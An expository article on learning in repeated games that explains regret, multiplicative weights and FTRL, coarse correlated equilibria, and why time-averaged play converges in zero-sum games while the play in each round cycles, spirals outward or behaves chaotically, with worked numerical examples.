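# Time-average and last-iterate convergence of learning in games

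## What does a no-regret guarantee promise?

The theory of learning in games studies players who play the same game repeatedly and adjust their actions based on past results. The players can be people, firms, bidding programs, or two copies of one program that train against each other. Many learning rules guarantee that, in the long run, a player does about as well as if it had picked the single best action at the start and stuck to it. The player's regret is the amount by which it falls short of that benchmark, and a no-regret rule is one that drives average regret to zero. *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2025) describes these rules as among the premier ways to compute equilibria, with uses including superhuman poker programs, strong Stratego and Diplomacy programs, and the alignment of large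 language models.

The guarantee concerns averages over the whole history of play, and it is easy to read more into it than that.

### Matching pennies

Two players, Row and Column, each put down a coin. If the coins match, Row wins 1 from Column. If they differ, Column wins 1 from Row. One player's gain is always the other's loss, which makes the game zero-sum.

A player who always shows heads will lose to anyone who notices, so it is better to randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions. If Row shows heads with probability p and Column shows heads with probability q, Row's expected gain per round is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). This is zero if either player shows heads with probability 1/2, whatever the other does. When both do so, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. This is the only Nash equilibrium in matching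 pennies.

For a general zero-sum game, write M(x, y) for Row's expected loss when Row uses mixed strategy x and Column uses y. Row wants M small and Column wants it large. Von Neumann's minmax theorem states that it makes no difference who has to announce a strategy first:

min over x of max over y of M(x, y) = max over y of min over x of M(x, y) = v.

The number v is the value of the game. An equilibrium strategy guarantees Row a loss of at most v against any opponent, and linear programming can find such a strategy. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, give three reasons to learn a strategy instead. Row may not know the loss matrix, the matrix may be too large to solve, and the opponent may not be trying to maximize Row's loss, in which case Row can lose much less than v by adapting.

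### Regret

In Freund and Schapire's model of repeated play, the learner picks a mixed strategy x(t) in each round t, and the environment picks y(t), possibly with knowledge of x(t). The learner then sees the loss that each of its n actions would have brought, and suffers M(x(t), y(t)). (Under bandit feedback, a harder setting, each player observes only the payoff of the action it actually took.) After T rounds the learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight:

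Reg(T) = Σ M(x(t), y(t)) − min over i of Σ M(i, y(t)), with both sums over t = 1, …, T.

Suppose Column showed tails in 60 of 100 rounds of matching pennies. Row would have won 60 − 40 = 20 by always showing tails. If Row actually won 12, its regret is 8, or 0.08 per round. This comparison holds Column's coins fixed, although a real opponent might have reacted if Row had always shown tails. Regret also doesn't measure how much Row could have won by switching at the right moments.

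A learner is no-regret if Reg(T)/T tends to zero or below whatever the other players do. No deterministic rule guarantees this. If Column knows Row's rule, Column can show the opposite side of the coin every time, so Row loses T in T rounds. Over the same rounds, the total losses from always playing heads and always playing tails sum to zero, so at least one of them is zero or less, and Row's regret is at least T.

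Fictitious play, the obvious rule of choosing a best reply to the opponent's average past play, also fails to guarantee no regret. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) shows this with a game in which two players earn something only if they choose the same action. If both choose L, the first player earns 1 and the second earns √2. If both choose R, these payoffs are swapped. Players who start on different actions always switch at the same time, so they never match and earn nothing. Each would have averaged at least √2/(1 + √2), about 0.59, per round by playing some fixed action.

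### Multiplicative weights

What goes wrong in both cases is that the player jumps all the way to one action and so becomes predictable. Multiplicative weights (MWU) moves gradually instead. It starts from equal probabilities, and after each round it multiplies each action's probability by a factor that shrinks with the action's loss ℓ(i), then rescales:

x(i) at t + 1 = x(i) at t · exp(−η ℓ(i)) / Σ over j of x(j) at t · exp(−η ℓ(j)).

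The step size η sets how strongly the learner reacts to losses. Multiplying out the past updates shows that the probability of action i is proportional to exp(−η L(i)), where L(i) is its total loss so far. If Column keeps showing tails in matching pennies, Row's loss each round is 1 for heads and −1 for tails. With η = 0.1, Row's probability of heads falls from 0.50 to 0.45 after one round and to 0.12 after ten.

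MWU belongs to a family with the name follow the regularised leader (FTRL). Every rule in the family picks the mixed strategy x that minimises

Σ over i of x(i) L(i) + R(x)/η,

where R is a penalty, or regulariser, that keeps the strategy smooth. Without R the rule collapses into fictitious play. With the negative entropy R(x) = Σ x(i) log x(i), the minimum lies where L(i) + (log x(i) + 1)/η is the same for every action, and solving for x(i) gives back exp(−η L(i)) up to rescaling, which is MWU. The squared Euclidean norm yields another member, one that can drop an action's probability to exactly zero. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, describe the loss term as exploitation and the penalty as exploration.

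The regret bound for MWU has a short proof. Let losses lie between 0 and 1, and let β = exp(−η). Each action i has a weight that starts at 1 and is multiplied by β^ℓ(i) each round, where ℓ(i) is the action's loss in that round.

1. For a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, β^ℓ is at most 1 − (1 − β)ℓ, because the curve lies below the straight line between its end points. In each round the total weight therefore shrinks at least by the factor 1 − (1 − β) M(x(t), y(t)).
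2. The total weight starts at n. After T rounds it is at most n · exp(−(1 − β) · learner's total loss).
3. The total weight is also at least the weight of the best action alone, which is β raised to that action's total loss L*.
4. Taking logarithms and combining gives: learner's total loss ≤ (L* · ln(1/β) + ln n) / (1 − β).

With β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln n / T)), Freund and Schapire obtain an average regret of at most

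Δ(T) = √(2 ln n / T) + (ln n)/T.

This rate is uniform, meaning that it depends only on the number of rounds and the logarithm of the number of actions. The choice of β requires the learner to know T in advance. Mertikopoulos and colleagues mention the standard workaround, which is to cut the step size by a constant factor after each window of rounds, with each window twice as long as the last.

If Row had played an equilibrium strategy in every round, Row would have lost at most v per round, so at least one fixed action would have done no worse than that on average. Row therefore loses at most v + Δ(T) per round on average by using MWU, against any opponent.

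### Four ways to be close to equilibrium

To say how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game, researchers use the duality gap:

Gap(x, y) = max over y′ of M(x, y′) − min over x′ of M(x′, y).

Adding and subtracting M(x, y) splits the gap into the amount Column could gain by best responding to x and the amount Row could gain by best responding to y. Neither amount can be negative, and their sum is zero exactly when (x, y) is a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies the gap is |2p − 1| + |2q − 1|, which ranges from 0 to 2.

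One can apply this measure to several pairs of strategies. The time average is the average of each player's strategies over all rounds so far, and the last iterate is the pair used in the current round. A random iterate is the pair used in a round drawn uniformly from those played, and the best iterate is the pair from the round closest to equilibrium. Grand-Clément (2024) describes the corresponding notions of convergence together in *On the convergence of learning dynamics in games*.

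| Notion of convergence | Quantity that must tend to zero |
|---|---|
| Time average | Gap of the averaged strategies |
| Last iterate | Gap in round T |
| Random iterate | Average of the gaps in rounds 1 to T |
| Best iterate | Smallest gap in rounds 1 to T |

Last-iterate convergence implies random-iterate convergence, which in turn implies best-iterate convergence. Random-iterate convergence also implies convergence of the time average, because the gap is convex and so the gap of an average cannot exceed the average of the gaps. Convergence of the time average does not imply any of the three.

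For example, suppose Row shows heads with probability 0.9 for 50 rounds and 0.1 for the next 50. Row's average probability of heads is 0.5, which is the equilibrium strategy. But if Column best responds, playing tails in the first half and heads in the second, Column gains 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in every round, or 80 in total.

A no-regret Row could not keep losing like that. Always showing heads against this Column would have lost 50 and then won 50, so Row's regret over 100 rounds is 80, which is large. Low regret rules out steady exploitation by the opponent Row actually faces, but it still allows both players' strategies to keep shifting together. For example, over four blocks of 25 rounds, Row might show heads with probability 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, while Column does so with probability 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. Row's expected gain per round is then 0.64, −0.64, 0.64 and −0.64, which sums to zero.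 Any fixed action would also have earned zero, because the other player showed heads with probability 0.5 on average. Both players therefore end with zero regret, and their average strategies are exactly at the equilibrium. Yet the duality gap is 1.6 out of a possible 2 in every round, so the last, random and best iterates are all equally bad. A newcomer who took over either seat and knew the other side's current strategy could win 0.8 a round on average.

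That schedule is invented for the arithmetic, although Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that idealised FTRL players do cycle in games like this one. Regret cannot capture the swings because it compares the whole history of play with a single action. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* that the gaps summed over all rounds equal the players' combined dynamic regret, a stricter quantity that compares each round's play with the best action for that round.

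### From low regret to coarse correlated equilibrium

In games with any number of players and any payoffs, low regret leads to a looser kind of equilibrium, called a coarse correlated equilibrium. Suppose a mediator draws a joint action, one action for each player, from a publicly known distribution z and privately tells each player its part. Before the draw, every player must choose between following whatever the mediator recommends and committing to one fixed action. If no player gains on average from committing to a fixed action, z is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, but the set of coarse correlated equilibria is usually much larger, because z can correlate the players' actions, while players in a Nash equilibrium randomize independently.

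Repeated play has no mediator, but the history of play serves the same purpose. Let z(T) be the empirical distribution of joint play, which gives the share of the T rounds in which each joint action occurred. Write u(z) for a given player's expected payoff under z, and u(k, z) for that player's expected payoff from always playing action k while the others act as in z.

1. The player's average payoff over the T rounds is u(z(T)), since an average over rounds is the same thing as an expectation over the shares.
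2. Had the player used action k throughout, with everyone else's play unchanged, its average payoff would have been u(k, z(T)). Only the frequencies of the others' joint actions matter here.
3. The player's average regret is the largest difference between these two quantities: Reg(T)/T = max over k of u(k, z(T)) − u(z(T)).
4. If this is at most ε for every player, no player could have gained more than ε per round by committing to a fixed action, so z(T) is a coarse correlated equilibrium up to an error of ε.
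5. As the average regrets vanish, ε tends to zero. Payoffs vary continuously with z, and the set of distributions is closed and bounded, so every point around which z(T) accumulates satisfies the equilibrium conditions exactly. The distance from z(T) to the set of coarse correlated equilibria therefore tends to zero.

The players can use different rules, and no player needs to know the others' payoffs or even that it is in a game. When players draw their actions at random, the result holds with probability one.

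The proof does not identify a particular equilibrium. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk stress that z(T) can approach the set without approaching any one point in it, and that even if z(T) converges to a point, that point need not be a Nash equilibrium. Some outcomes in the set are good for everyone and others are not, so welfare bounds derived from regret must hold for the worst one.

### Why zero-sum games give more

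In a two-player zero-sum game low regret yields a Nash equilibrium, provided one looks at the averages. Let x̄ and ȳ be the players' time-averaged strategies. Row's regret and Column's regret are

Reg of Row = Σ M(x(t), y(t)) − T · min over x of M(x, ȳ),

Reg of Column = T · max over y of M(x̄, y) − Σ M(x(t), y(t)).

The averages appear because M is linear in each strategy: the total loss of a fixed x against y(1), …, y(T) is T times its loss against ȳ. Now add the two lines. What Row lost, Column won, so the sums over actual play cancel. Dividing by T leaves

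Gap(x̄, ȳ) = (Reg of Row + Reg of Column) / T.

If each learner's rule guarantees an average regret of at most Δ(T), the duality gap of the averages is at most 2Δ(T), so neither player could gain more than that by unilaterally switching from x̄ or ȳ. Hait and colleagues credit the link between summed regret and the averages to Freund and Schapire's *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999). The cancellation works for any no-regret rules, and in a zero-sum game the players' marginal strategies in any coarse correlated equilibrium form a Nash equilibrium.

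The same identity proves the minmax theorem. The difference between the min-max and the max-min is never negative, and it is at most Gap(x̄, ȳ) for any pair of strategies. No-regret learning makes the gap of the average strategies arbitrarily small, so the difference must be zero. In Freund and Schapire's 1996 version, Column best responds to x(t) in every round, so its regret cannot be positive, and the gap of the averages is at most Δ(T) instead of 2Δ(T).

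With numbers put in, the bound is useful but slow. For two MWU learners with n actions each and losses between 0 and 1, 2Δ(T) comes to:

| Actions per player | T = 100 | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.249 | 0.0237 | 0.0024 |
| 10 | 0.475 | 0.0434 | 0.0043 |
| 1,000 | 0.882 | 0.0757 | 0.0074 |

The gap cannot exceed 1 on this scale, so the bound guarantees almost nothing after 100 rounds with a thousand actions. Going from ten actions to a thousand less than doubles the bound, but tightening it takes many more rounds. With ten actions per player, the bound falls to 0.1 after about 1,930 rounds and to 0.01 after about 185,000. In matching pennies at stakes of 1, losses run from −1 to 1, which doubles the bound, and the averages after 10,000 rounds are within 0.047 of equilibrium.

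These are upper bounds, and the actual averages may well be closer to equilibrium. The bounds apply to the pair of average strategies, which the players may never have used in any round. In the self-play procedure that Grand-Clément describes, the program stops at round T and returns the averages, so someone who wants a near-equilibrium strategy for future use can take x̄. The theorem gives no such guarantee to a learner that continues from its latest strategy x(T).

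### Dominated actions

Outside zero-sum games, a no-regret guarantee can be very weak. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk construct a game in which a coarse correlated equilibrium puts all its weight on strictly dominated actions, meaning actions for which some alternative gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do. Most people would expect any sensible learning process to eliminate such actions.

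Two players want to coordinate on A or on B. Each action has an inferior duplicate, A⁻ or B⁻, which coordinates just as well but lowers the payoff of the player who uses it by ε. With a payoff of 1 for coordination, the row player's payoffs are as follows, and the column player's are symmetric.

| | A | A⁻ | B | B⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A⁻ | 1 − ε | 1 − ε | −ε | −ε |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
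| B⁻ | −ε | −ε | 1 − ε | 1 − ε |

For any positive ε, A strictly dominates A⁻ and B strictly dominates B⁻. If the two players are at (A⁻, A⁻) half the time and at (B⁻, B⁻) the other half, each earns 1 − ε. A player who always chose A, or always chose B, would avoid the penalty but meet the other player only half the time, and so would earn 1/2. As long as ε is at most 1/2, no fixed action does better than 1 − ε, so the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium. With ε = 0.1, each player has no regret and earns 0.9, but could have earned 1 by replacing every A⁻ with A and every B⁻ with B.

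Regret does not count that replacement, because it compares play only with a single action used throughout. In a correlated equilibrium in the strict sense, players hear their recommendation before deciding whether to deviate, which excludes strictly dominated actions. This protection can fail when the equilibrium is only approximate. *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* (2022) cites examples in which players in an approximate correlated equilibrium always use iteratively dominated actions, which are those removed by repeatedly deleting dominated actions from the game. In these examples, the approximation error must be exponentially small to rule this out.

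*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) shows the same effect as the game with duplicates in a congestion game, where resources cost more as more players use them. Each of two players needs one of two main resources and can add a third that only increases their cost. In the equilibrium, the players take different main resources, with each of the two possible assignments occurring half the time, and both always add the useless third. A player who always used the first resource alone would share it with the other player half the time, for an average cost of 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 2 = 1.5, which is more than the player's equilibrium cost.

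Some no-regret learners could end up there. Suppose each player in the game with duplicates follows a rule of alternating between A⁻ and B⁻ in step with the other, and switching permanently to MWU if the other ever departs from the pattern. When both players use this rule, each earns 0.9 a round and has no regret. If the other player departs from the pattern, the regret bound for MWU applies after the switch, and the earlier rounds add at most a constant. The rule therefore meets the definition of no-regret, but two players who use it will choose dominated actions forever.

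It is also an odd rule that nobody would use in practice, and the usual rules behave better. Under MWU, if A's payoff exceeds that of A⁻ by at least 0.1 in every round, the probability of A⁻ relative to A is multiplied by at most exp(−0.1η) each time, so with η = 0.1 the ratio falls below 1 in 20,000 after 1,000 rounds. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that rules that choose only actions with positive regret also abandon strictly dominated actions, and that their method covers exponential weights of the MWU type. *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021) defines a narrower equilibrium concept, co-undominated coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player uses an action that is weakly dominated relative to what the others actually play. The paper links this concept closely to "mean-based" learners, which rarely choose an action whose past performance is clearly worse than the best.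 A user who wants protection against dominated play therefore needs to check the specific rule, because a no-regret guarantee alone does not provide it.

### Averages that are no equilibrium

The other limit comes from averaging each player's strategies separately. This is harmless in a zero-sum game, but in other games it can remove the correlation between the players' actions that made their play good.

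Two friends want to meet at L or at R. Meeting at L gives them payoffs of 2 and 1, meeting at R gives them 1 and 2, and missing each other gives both 0. Suppose they alternate, L one day and R the next. Each day's play is a Nash equilibrium, each friend earns 1.5 on average, and neither has any regret, since the best fixed choice would have earned only 1. Each friend's average strategy is half L and half R. If they chose independently with these probabilities, they would miss each other half the time and earn 0.75 each on average, and the friend who prefers L could raise that to 1 by always going to L. Play is therefore in equilibrium in every round but the average strategies are not, the reverse of the matching pennies example. The joint distribution z(T) preserves the fact that the friends always met. It is a coarse correlated equilibrium, as the general theorem requires, but it is not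 a product of two independent strategies.

In some games, the players' average strategies never converge. In Lloyd Shapley's counterexample to fictitious play, two players each have three actions. They earn nothing if they choose the same one, and otherwise exactly one of them earns 1, according to a cyclic pattern. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability 1/3. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show that for their class of no-regret rules, the average strategies almost surely approach either this equilibrium or a hexagon, called the Shapley polygon, around which they keep circling. In the continuous-time version of fictitious play, which these rules come to resemble as their regret vanishes, almost every path ends up on the hexagon. The circling slows down because each new round counts for less in a longer average, but it never stops, even as both players' average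 regret tends to zero.

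## What does play itself do when no-regret learners meet?

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' average strategies approach equilibrium, so any movement that persists must be in the strategies they play each round. In the simplest game with such movement, one player picks any number x to make f(x, y) = xy small, while the other picks any number y to make it large. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. Matching pennies is the same game with the numbers limited to between −1 and 1, since Row's expected gain is the product of 2p − 1 and 2q − 1.

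### The gradient spiral

Under gradient descent ascent (GDA), both players step along their own payoff gradients at the same time. The slope of xy is y in the x direction and x in the y direction, so

x(t+1) = x(t) − η y(t),

y(t+1) = y(t) + η x(t).

The squared distance from equilibrium after the step is

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²),

because the cross terms −2ηxy and +2ηxy cancel. Each step therefore multiplies the distance by √(1 + η²), wherever the players are. With η = 0.1 the factor is about 1.005, which compounds to 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145, over 1,000 steps. Each step also turns the pair (x, y) by about 0.1 radians around the equilibrium, so one lap takes 63 steps and the 1,000 steps make about 16 laps.

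Smaller steps slow the growth. At η = 0.01 the distance grows by only 5% in 1,000 steps, although the players also complete fewer than two laps. No schedule of shrinking steps can bring them closer to equilibrium, because each step multiplies the distance by a factor above 1. If the squares of the step sizes have a finite sum, the distance levels off above its starting value.

Here even the averages fail to converge. Adding up the updates shows that the average of the pairs played over T steps is |z(T) − z(0)|/(ηT) from equilibrium, where z = (x, y). For players who start at distance 1 with η = 0.1, this is about 1.45 after 1,000 steps, farther than where they started. The regret bounds for MWU do not apply, because they assume losses within a fixed range, and in this game the losses grow with the strategies, which, unlike probabilities, are unbounded.

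### Closed orbits in continuous time

GDA drifts outward because its steps have finite size. If the players take ever smaller steps ever more often, GDA approaches the differential equations dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x. The derivative of x² + y² is then −2xy + 2xy = 0, so the point (x, y) moves in a circle.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues study FTRL in the same limit. Each player still weighs its actions' total payoffs so far against the penalty R, but now updates continuously. With the entropy penalty, this is the continuous-time version of MWU, known in biology as the replicator dynamics. An action's probability then grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the player's average payoff. *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization* (Mertikopoulos and Sandholm, 2014) extends several properties of the replicator dynamics to general penalties, including the convergence of time averages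 to equilibrium in zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, one that gives every action a positive probability.

These learners have very low regret, but their play does not settle. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that a player's total regret never exceeds the difference between the largest and smallest values of R, which is ln n for the entropy penalty with n actions. Average regret therefore falls like 1/t, compared with 1/√T for the usual guarantee in discrete rounds.

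Matching pennies is simple enough to follow exactly. Let D be Row's lead for heads, meaning the total payoff of heads minus that of tails, and let E be the same for Column. Then

dD/dt = 2(2q − 1) and dE/dt = −2(2p − 1).

With the entropy penalty, ln p(1 − p) changes at the rate −(2p − 1) · dD/dt, and the corresponding formula holds for Column's ln q(1 − q). The two rates are −2(2p − 1)(2q − 1) and +2(2p − 1)(2q − 1). They sum to zero, so the product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) stays constant.

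Suppose Row starts with p = 0.9 and Column with q = 0.5, which makes the product 0.0225. Column shifts towards tails to exploit Row, and by the time p has fallen to 0.82, q is down to 0.18. Row then follows, and the pair passes through (0.5, 0.1), (0.1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) before it returns to (0.9, 0.5). The duality gap swings between 0.8 and about 1.26, but p and q each average exactly 1/2 over a full lap. This is because Row's lead D returns to its starting value, so 2q − 1 must average zero over the lap, and the same goes for 2p − 1.

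### Why almost every path returns

In larger games the paths need not form closed loops. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove a weaker property for every two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium. From almost every starting point (all but a set of zero volume), continuous-time FTRL returns arbitrarily close to where it started, infinitely often. This is called Poincaré recurrence, after Henri Poincaré's 1890 work on the three-body problem. The proof combines a fact about volume with a conserved quantity.

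FTRL dynamics preserve volume in the space of leads, where an action's lead is its cumulative payoff minus that of a fixed benchmark action for the same player. The leads determine the player's strategy, because adding the same amount to all of a player's cumulative payoffs does not change the FTRL strategy. How fast Row's leads grow depends on Column's strategy and not on Row's own leads, and the same holds for Column with the roles reversed. By Liouville's formula, the volume of a set of moving points changes only if some coordinate's speed depends on that same coordinate. No coordinate's speed does here, so a small set of starting points keeps its volume as it moves. The set may stretch and bend, but it cannot shrink to a point.

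This does not yet rule out convergence, because the leads might grow without bound. When Row's lead for heads grows from 100 to 200, the probability of tails falls from e⁻¹⁰⁰ to e⁻²⁰⁰, so Row's strategy has practically stopped changing.

The conserved quantity excludes this. Let x* be a player's strategy in the interior equilibrium, s the player's vector of total payoffs, and R*(s) the largest value of Σ x(i) s(i) − R(x) over all mixed strategies x. Define

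G = Σ over players of [R*(s) − Σ over i of x*(i) s(i)].

1. The derivative of R* with respect to s(i) is the probability that FTRL currently gives to action i. Each player's term in G therefore changes at a rate equal to what the player earns now minus what x* would earn now against the same opponent.
2. The two players' current earnings sum to zero.
3. At an interior equilibrium, all of a player's actions do equally well against the opponent's equilibrium strategy, a standard property that *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (2026) recalls. Row's x* therefore earns the value of the game to Row, whatever Column is playing, and Column's x* earns the negative of that value. These also sum to zero.
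4. G therefore never changes.

For MWU, G equals, up to a constant, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of current play from equilibrium, Σ x*(i) ln(x*(i)/x(i)), summed over players. In matching pennies, G is constant exactly when p(1 − p)q(1 − q) is. G would grow without limit if any action's probability approached zero. Since G stays fixed, the leads stay bounded.

The copies of the blob at times 1, 2, 3 and so on all have the same volume, and infinitely many of them cannot fit into a bounded region without overlapping. So the blob at some time m overlaps with the blob at a later time n. Running both backwards by m shows that the blob at time n − m overlaps with the original one, so some point has returned to the blob it started in. Poincaré's theorem shows more strongly that almost every point in the blob returns infinitely many times.

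The result still holds when the two players use different penalties, and it extends to networks in which each pair of neighbours plays a zero-sum game. Mertikopoulos and colleagues plot a three-player version of matching pennies in which the path circles a line of equilibria. With the squared Euclidean penalty, an action's probability can fall to zero and later recover, which puts kinks in the path.

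Some games have no interior equilibrium. Matching pennies has none if Row may also forfeit 1.5 instead of showing a coin. Row loses at most 1 by showing a coin, so forfeiting is a dominated action. Under the entropy penalty, its probability tends to zero, as it would under MWU in rounds, leaving matching pennies. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm show that with the Euclidean penalty, dominated actions disappear in finite time.

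The pattern is similar even when no action is dominated. G decreases while the players still use actions that appear in no equilibrium. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that play approaches the set of strategies that use only equilibrium actions, and they describe it as wandering there forever. *A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games* (2023) illustrates both kinds of behaviour with variants of matching pennies. The players converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is pure, meaning that neither player randomises.

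### From orbits to outward spirals

Actual learners update in rounds. In each round, FTRL moves the totals in a straight line, in the direction the continuous version would take at that moment. That direction is tangent to the surface on which G is constant. Because G is convex, the points with lower G form a convex set, which the tangent line never enters. A step can therefore only raise G or leave it unchanged. For GDA on xy, for example, the surface is a circle, and a step along its tangent always ends outside it.

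Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, MWU follows the same spiral as GDA. Multiply the leads D and E by η, so that they include the step size. One round then changes them to D + 2η(2q − 1) and E − 2η(2p − 1). Close to equilibrium 2q − 1 is about E/2 and 2p − 1 about D/2, which gives

D + ηE and E − ηD.

The distance again grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) per round. If the players start 0.001 away from (0.5, 0.5) with η = 0.1, they are about 0.012 away after 500 rounds.

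Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that this outward movement is general. In games with an interior equilibrium, they give a lower bound on the change in the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which implies that MWU moves away from equilibrium and towards the boundary, where some action has probability zero. Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, independently reaches the same conclusion for any constant step size, and notes that some researchers had expected MWU to behave like the replicator dynamics.

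Players can move towards the boundary without settling on one action. For two-player games whose only equilibrium is fully mixed, Cheung shows that with a small enough step size, at least two action probabilities repeatedly rise above some fixed level and fall arbitrarily close to zero. In matching pennies, the players move around near the edges of the square of possible (p, q), staying close to the corners for long periods.

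These theorems assume that players respond to each other's full mixed strategies, but real players draw actions at random and see only the results. In *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras (2021) let each player draw an action and update on the payoffs that all its actions would have earned against the opponent's draw. Even players who start at equilibrium leave it, because a single draw shifts their weights. In games with a fully mixed equilibrium (with rational probabilities), the share of rounds spent in any fixed region away from the boundary tends to zero. In two-player games, the players spend almost all their time on strategies that are effectively pure. In matching pennies, such strategies are about as far as possible from the equilibrium, where each player chooses heads or tails with equal probability.

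### Chaos

The blob argument also works in rounds, with a different outcome. In matching pennies, one round of MWU multiplies the area of a tiny blob of leads by

1 + 16η² p(1 − p)q(1 − q).

At equilibrium this is 1 + η², the square of the factor in the GDA spiral, and it approaches 1 towards the edges. Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, find the same form in every two-player zero-sum game. Volume in the space of total payoffs grows by a factor of 1 + Cη² plus terms of order η⁴. C is a variance, so it cannot be negative. It is positive whenever every action has positive probability, except in trivial games where neither player's best action depends on what the other does.

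The volume therefore grows exponentially as long as the step size is small enough and every probability stays above some fixed level. A set with a large volume must contain points that are far apart, so some nearby starting points separate exponentially fast. Cheung and Piliouras call this Lyapunov chaos. They measure it by the Lyapunov time, the time a small initial error takes to double, and show that this time is at most of order 1/η². Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, an error doubles in about 139 rounds with η = 0.1 and in about 13,900 rounds with η = 0.01.

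This definition of chaos is weaker than the word may suggest. GDA on xy satisfies it, since the difference between two runs grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) at every step, yet the spiral is regular and easy to forecast from an exact starting point. Cheung and Piliouras cite simulations in which play looks irregular in a stronger sense, in versions of rock-paper-scissors and in random games where one player's gain tends to be the other's loss. A different kind of chaos occurs with MWU in congestion games.

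Exponential growth also cannot go on forever. Payoffs lie between −1 and 1, so each total (again multiplied by η) changes by at most η per round, and the blob stays inside a box whose sides grow only linearly. The volume of the box is a polynomial in t, which an exponential would eventually exceed, so some points must leave the region of exponential growth before then.

Cheung and Piliouras (2020), in *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism*, use this argument to derive two properties of MWU in zero-sum games. The first, which they call unavoidability, is that under mild conditions, any region that stays clear of the boundary contains a dense set of starting points from which play eventually leaves the region. The second, extremism, is that under further conditions on the payoffs, a dense set of starting points leads to a moment when each player puts a probability of at least 1 − δ on a single action,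 however small δ > 0 is. This can happen even when players start very close to a fully mixed equilibrium, and they may enter and leave such states infinitely often.

The extremism theorem is weaker than it sounds. A dense set comes arbitrarily close to every point but may still have zero volume, as the fractions do on the number line. The theorem also requires an extremely small step size η, below about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ in matching pennies with δ = 0.05. This condition is sufficient and may not be necessary, but for practical step sizes, the 2018 theorems on drift to the boundary are better evidence.

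Cheung and Piliouras also caution that, near the boundary, volume can expand in the space of payoffs while the strategies barely differ. For example, a player is almost certain to choose heads whether its payoff lead is 100 or 200.

Shrinking the steps at the rate usually used for regret guarantees does not necessarily prevent the drift. Cheung and Piliouras (2019) show that with η proportional to 1/√t and a large enough constant, play from a dense set of starting points still leaves any region that keeps a fixed distance from the boundary. The GDA spiral also keeps growing when η = c/√t, with its distance from equilibrium increasing roughly like t^(c²/2). Adding a forecast of the next payoff to MWU makes volume contract instead of expand in zero-sum games.

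### Vanishing regret with a fixed step size

A fixed step size η normally rules out a no-regret guarantee, because the general bound for FTRL then leaves an average regret of order η however long play continues. Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, show that two GDA learners can do better against each other. Their version of GDA is FTRL with the squared Euclidean penalty. Each learner keeps unbounded running totals of its payoffs and plays the valid probabilities closest to those totals scaled by η.

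In a zero-sum game with two actions per player and a single, fully mixed equilibrium, total regret grows no faster than √T for any fixed step size. Average regret therefore vanishes, and the average strategies converge to the exact equilibrium. But unless the players start at equilibrium, their strategies in each round move away from it. After finitely many rounds, at least one player is playing a pure strategy in every round.

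In one of their examples, matching pennies with η = 1, both players start with a lead of 1 for heads. Row's lead rises by 2 when Column shows heads, since heads would have won 1 and tails would have lost 1, and falls by 2 when Column shows tails. Column's lead falls by 2 when Row shows heads and rises by 2 when Row shows tails. The leads are always odd, and with this step size a player whose lead is 1 or more shows heads for certain.

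Row wins the first round, loses the next two, wins the next three, and so on, with each streak one round longer than the last. A streak ends when the losing player switches sides. After k streaks, k(k + 1)/2 rounds have passed.

| Streaks | Rounds | Row's total regret | Row's average regret | Gap of the averages | Gap in every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 2 |
| 20 | 210 | 10 | 0.048 | 0.095 | 2 |
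| 100 | 5,050 | 50 | 0.0099 | 0.020 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 500 | 0.0010 | 0.0020 | 2 |

In every round, the strategies played are as far from equilibrium as they can be, yet their averages come very close to it. The general proof shows how both can happen.

1. Up to a constant, a player's regret is at most the sum over rounds of (x(t+1) − x(t)) multiplied by the payoffs in round t. Rounds in which the player's strategy does not change add nothing.
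2. Strategies change in only a bounded number of rounds per quarter turn around the equilibrium, so each quarter turn adds at most a constant to regret. In the example, a quarter turn is one streak, and one player switches at the end of it.
3. Each quarter turn also moves the leads outwards by a roughly constant amount. In the example, the sizes of the two leads add up to 2 at the start and to 2 more after each streak.
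4. The leads move at a limited speed, so a wider turn takes longer. The k-th quarter turn lasts for a number of rounds proportional to k, and T rounds contain about √T quarter turns.

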